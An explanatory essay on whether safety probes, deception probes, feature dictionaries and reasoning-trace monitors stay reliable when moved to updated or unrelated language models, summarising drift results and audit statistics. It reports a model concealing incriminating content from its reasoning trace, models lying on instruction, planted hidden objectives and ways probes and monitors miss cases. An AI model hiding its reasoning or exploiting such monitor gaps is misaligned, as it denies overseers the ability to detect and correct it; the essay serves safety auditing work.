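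Researchers usually score a probe by its *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, and moving them to the successors changed the AUC by −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

Tsatsos found that the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors' activations. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts. By simple geometry, a 30-degree rotation should leave the probe with cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two classes. On the reasoning models, where the predicted share was 82% to 86%, the probes kept 88% to 98%. A probe's score depends only on movement along the probe's own direction, so any part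 of the rotation perpendicular to that direction doesn't affect it.

A much larger rotation did coincide with a failure. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that when a direction fitted on a base model to detect harmful prompts was applied to that model's descendants, AUC fell by at most 0.010 in three of four families. In the fourth, Gemma-3, instruction tuning had rotated the direction by 73 degrees, AUC fell by 0.057, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 75.1% to 17.5%.

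AUC can hide a collapse like this because it averages over all possible thresholds, while a monitor in use has a single threshold, usually a strict one. Tsatsos's probes also drifted at a fixed threshold, even though their AUC stayed stable. They flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Changing the data had an even larger effect than changing the model. On the same base models, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another collection.

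Narrower updates can do more damage than the heavy retraining that Tsatsos studied. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that probes mostly kept working after quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits, but often failed after fine-tuning. Probes for private information degraded most. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that light fine-tuning on refusals lowered the AUC of probes on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by roughly 0.08 to 0.10. Relative representations, which compare each input with a set of anchors, recovered much of that loss.

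The refusal training changed exactly what the probe reads, but retraining a behaviour need not break its probe. Duan found that probes for refusal were comparatively stable. Model size may matter too, since Tsatsos's smallest model had 7 billion parameters. Nobody can yet predict from the type of update which probes will fail, so there is good reason to follow Duan's advice and recheck every probe after fine-tuning.

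### Probes on unrelated models

A probe trained on GPT-2 would run on Pythia-160M because their layers have the same width, but its output would be meaningless without relative representations or a map between the two models.

Even within the Pythia family, a probe translated from one model to another can fail on some subjects. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that probes using only a few features, translated from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, worked reasonably well on most datasets but not on those about code and language. Retraining the probes on the same features in the larger model restored their performance, so the translated features held the information and only the old probe weights were wrong.

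*Rift* (2026) reports that probes for lying transfer between model families, based on tests in a small Qwen, a small Phi-3 and a small SmolLM2. Each model answered 24 factual questions, once honestly and once under instructions to play a game of fiction and lie. The experiment made the models comparable by using relative representations, with 48 neutral prompts as anchors. Probes trained on one model and tested on another had an average AUC of 0.933, which was 0.821 when the test also used a different way of eliciting lies.

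The lying prompts were longer than the honest ones, so the probe might have been detecting prompt length. After padding made the lengths equal, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 held at 0.87 to 0.90. From Qwen to Phi-3, it fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe ranked almost every honest answer above the lies. *Rift* treats this result as unresolved because the padding disturbed Phi-3 more than the other models. The study used 24 facts and instructed the models to lie, so it is weak evidence about deception that a model starts on its own.

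Transfer can also fail completely. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for moral frameworks, when moved between a Llama and a Qwen model, did no better than always guessing the second model's average distribution. By contrast, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that probes for harmful behaviour beat chance in every direction of transfer among six fine-tuned models, though a tool meant to catch rare cases needs to do more than beat chance.

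A deception probe that transfers well may still be detecting something other than deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examines training data in which 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples may contain no deception, because the model gave the correct answer despite an instruction to deceive. The probe scored these examples just as high as the successful lies, which suggests that it detected the instruction. Such a probe should transfer easily, since any model that processes the prompt will represent the instruction somewhere.

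The team can guard against this by training a second classifier on only the words of each text. On XSTest, Tsatsos's word-based classifier reached an AUC of 0.73, far below the probes. On the prompts from other sources, it reached 0.64 and the probes reached 0.67 to 0.84, so the probes had lost much of their advantage.

Another option is to keep the probe on the first model and have that model read the second model's transcripts. *AgentDecept* (2026) did this with a probe on GLM-4.7-Flash, which read transcripts of conversations that a Gemini model had produced. This avoids translation and needs no access to the second model's internals, but the probe can respond only to what the second model wrote.

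If the team trains a new probe, it will probably get weaker results on a small model. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), researchers trained falsehood probes separately on nine models, and every probe scored far lower on the smallest model of each family.

### Steering vectors, feature labels and circuits

Steering vectors can transfer between model families through a fitted map or shared features, as earlier experiments on sycophancy showed, but they need a stricter test than probes do. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that a direction translated from a Qwen model raised the rate at which a Llama model followed the user's intent from 0.56 to 1.00. A random vector of the same length raised it to 0.69, so about 30% of the gain wasn't specific to the direction. A direction that works as a probe may still fail as a steering vector. In *Rift*, adding the direction that separated lies from honest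 answers to the activations never produced a plausible false answer in eight attempts at each setting.

Feature labels often still apply after fine-tuning. Tsatsos describes a 2024 test by Kissane and colleagues, who applied a dictionary trained on a base model to its chat version. For Mistral-7B, it preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting the next word, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model. For a small Gemma model, the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues later found that features from base models stayed relevant after fine-tuning but activated in different patterns. A label can therefore refer to a real feature in the new build but describe its behaviour wrongly.

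Tsatsos cites work by Prakash and colleagues, who traced the circuit a model uses to track which object has which property. After fine-tuning, the same parts did the same job more strongly. Refusal is less predictable, because Nguyen and colleagues found in 2026 that its circuit depends on the post-training method and that some methods create a separate refusal mechanism.

The evidence that findings carry over between unrelated models is much weaker. Sun and Toneva found little congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia. The heads that do a job can also change within a single training run. The team should test its list of GPT-2 heads only on GPT-2's descendants. For Pythia, it should keep the description of the steps and search for the heads that perform them.

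### Monitors that read written reasoning

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning trace works across models without translation, because they all write in the same language. But how much the trace reveals may change from one model to the next. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, as it is better able to control its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

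Architecture could widen this gap. A looped transformer passes activations through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes each word. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' fears that using such a design in Astra would encourage other companies to go further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

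The monitor's catch rate on A is therefore weak evidence of its catch rate on B, even if B's traces look just as tidy. The team should give B tasks with instructions to hide something, and measure how often the monitor catches it. Where the team can read B's activations, probes are a useful second check. In *Telling FIBS*, when probes and monitors that judged the text both wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on each model caught more of the steps after the start of a sabotage attempt.

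### Attempts to make an audit reusable

Labelling a dictionary of features takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to label one dictionary and connect each new model to it. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train a shared dictionary on a panel of models that researchers have already studied. For a new model, they run the panel on the same texts and fit one linear map, which predicts the new model's activations from the strengths of the panel's features. They then train a second dictionary on the part of the activations that the map fails to predict.

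The five models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. One atlas was trained without Mistral and another without Qwen, and copies of each missing model were then fine-tuned to pursue one of three odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The second dictionary's top-ranked feature matched the planted objective in all six runs. On Mistral, an ordinary sparse autoencoder ranked its best match 12th and a crosscoder ranked its best match ninth. Suppressing the second dictionary's strongest features removed the behaviour completely and left the control answers unchanged.

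This test was easier than a real audit because Wu and Che ranked the features by comparing transcripts that showed the objective with transcripts that did not. An auditor who has never heard of the dessert brand would not have those transcripts.

The shared labels also describe only part of each new model. The map left 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations unexplained, and 73% in Qwen's. The feature strengths come from the panel, not from the new model, so the new model's unusual response to a particular text can show up only in the second dictionary. For Qwen, that dictionary included a group of features linked to public order and media restrictions. Wu and Che note that a panel with models more closely related to Qwen might have absorbed these features.

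The most serious limitation is that anything the whole panel shares counts as normal. If all four reference models flatter their users and the new model does too, the atlas won't report the flattery as unusual.

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) reuse a labelled dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, instead of training one for the new model. They run the same 500,000 short texts through both models and record the strongest response to each text from every unit in the new model and every feature in the dictionary. They then fit a rotation between the two sets. A researcher can look up "chess" in the labels and get a ranked list of units in the new model. The team tried the method on GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama models, and estimates that it makes interpreting a new model ten to a hundred times cheaper.

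In the reported examples, the chess query found a Llama unit that responds to annotated games. A query about dreams found a looser match, a unit that responds to a passenger falling asleep on a plane. Some unit will always rank first, even if the new model has no unit for the concept, so the team should compare the top score with the top score after shuffling the texts. This method also has no second dictionary to reveal what Gemma lacks. With both methods, the labels suggest where to look in the new model, and each one still needs its own check.

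### One decision, worked through

Suppose one text in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe on model A catches 90% of harmful texts while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. On model B, with the threshold reset to flag 1% of harmless texts again, the probe catches 70% of harmful texts. The table shows the results for 100,000 texts, including a looser threshold on B that restores the 90% catch rate.

| | Probe on A | Probe on B | Probe on B, looser threshold |
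|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts caught | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| Harmful texts missed | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| False alarms | 999 | 999 | about 5,800 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8.3% | 6.5% | 1.5% |

The number of missed cases triples, but the total number of alarms falls only from 1,089 to 1,069, so someone watching the alarms would see nothing wrong. If the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow two bell curves of equal width, as assumed in the last column, reviewers would have to read about 240 more alarms for each extra harmful text they caught. Training a new probe on B would usually be better.

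On the same assumption, the probe's AUC is 0.995 on A and 0.978 on B, a drop that many people would consider negligible. Real scores can give lower catch rates than bell curves would. The probe in *AgentDecept* had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the falsifications at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns in a conversation, and 56.8% at a threshold that flagged 2%. A team that inherits a probe should ask for its catch rate at the threshold it plans to use.

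Measuring that rate takes few texts, but the team has to collect harmful ones deliberately, because a random sample of 1,000 texts would contain only about one. If the probe catches 35 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%, which rules out 90%. Resetting the threshold needs almost no labels, because only about one in 1,000 ordinary texts is likely to be harmful. The team can run 1,000 ordinary texts through B and set the threshold so that ten of them score above it.

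The team may also want to claim that B itself gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 299 runs, so about 300 runs without a failure support the claim with 95% confidence. A general shortcut, the *rule of three*, is that the failure rate is probably below 3/*n* after *n* runs without a failure. A claim of less than 0.1% needs about 3,000 such runs. If one failure turns up, the claim of less than 1% needs 473 runs in total.

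If the team uses the probe to find failures, it needs more runs because the probe misses some. A probe that catches 70% of failures turns a 1% failure rate into an apparent rate of 0.7%, so the team needs about 430 clean runs instead of 300. The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one request provide little more evidence than a few runs, and repeating a prompt under greedy decoding adds almost none.

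### What the rules allow

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a formal version of this decision. The Commission says signing the code is one way for developers to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the few developers whose models the Act treats as a systemic risk. For each risk, such as cyber attacks or loss of human control, a developer can classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, called the *safe reference model*. The developer then doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test the new model for that risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers also don't have to publish summaries of their safety reports for such models.

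The Code sets conditions for both models. The reference model must have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have gone on the market before the Code was published. The new model's developer must have enough insight into the reference model's architecture, abilities, tendencies and safety measures, and no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes this insight for a developer's own models. For other developers' models, the developer must have all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights.

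The new model must meet three conditions when compared with the reference model. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. Second, the new model must score no higher on light, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or small gains that don't increase the risk. Third, the two models must have no known difference that could foreseeably make the risk materially worse. The developer must also leave a wide safety margin for missing information and measurement error. If the reference model later no longer qualifies as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped.

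These conditions are sensible for a minor update, and they prevent a developer from treating a clearly more capable model as one. The word "known" weakens them, because a developer that has not looked for an internal difference does not know of one. Equal benchmark scores are poor evidence that none exists, as the BERT copies showed. The "negligible margin" also depends on the size of the test. On 200 questions, two models with a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors would differ by four points or more about a third of the time. A model that went on the market before the Code's publication can also serve as a reference without completing the assessment.

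Companies also rely on comparisons with earlier models in their own documents. Five of the seven main points in OpenAI's overview of Astra compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Readers can't work out Astra's failure rate from that comparison unless they know Sol's. OpenAI made more informative use of earlier work when it tested Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) found in earlier models, then attacked it with its newest automated tools. Astra is also much better at hacking than Sol, which would presumably rule out calling it "similarly safe" on cyber risk.

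### Inherit the findings or audit afresh

The main reason to inherit findings is to save work. Each of Tsatsos's four base models had at least two successors within months, and a full audit of each successor would need new labelled prompts, new dictionaries and new circuit searches. An auditor with a few days would spend all of them repeating old work. There is also decent evidence that findings carry over between close relatives, since most of the probes and dictionaries tested on a model's fine-tuned descendants kept most of their accuracy.

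The argument for auditing a new build from scratch is that the findings that don't carry over are hard to predict and easy to miss. Rotation angles between 17 and 35 degrees didn't predict which probes would weaken, and a probe can lose most of its catch rate while its AUC falls by a few hundredths. Old tools were also built for old problems, so a probe for harmful requests won't find a planted dessert advertisement, however well it transfers.

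For probes and test scores, the case for rechecking on the new build is close to settled, because it takes so little work. A few hundred runs, or about a thousand texts and one pass through the model, can replace an assumption with a measurement. Carrying over a clean result is harder to defend. Suppose A passed 3,000 test runs without a failure. If the team counts each of them as a tenth of a run on B, it has the equivalent of 300 clean runs and can claim a failure rate below 1% without testing B at all. But the evidence doesn't show that a tenth is the right weight, and for an unrelated model like Pythia the right weight could be almost zero.

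For dictionaries and circuits, it makes sense to start from A's labels and test the ones that matter for the decision at hand. Rebuilding dictionaries and circuits takes a lot of work, and a wrong label does limited harm if the team treats it as a guess.

How much open-ended searching B needs should depend on how it is related to A. If B is A with its weights stored in fewer digits, rerunning the old tests is probably enough. If B is a fine-tuned copy, the team should also look for new behaviour in the areas the fine-tuning targeted and for anything B could have learned from another model's outputs. Pythia-160M is unrelated to GPT-2, so the team should audit it as a new model, reusing only the tests and labelled texts from the GPT-2 audit.
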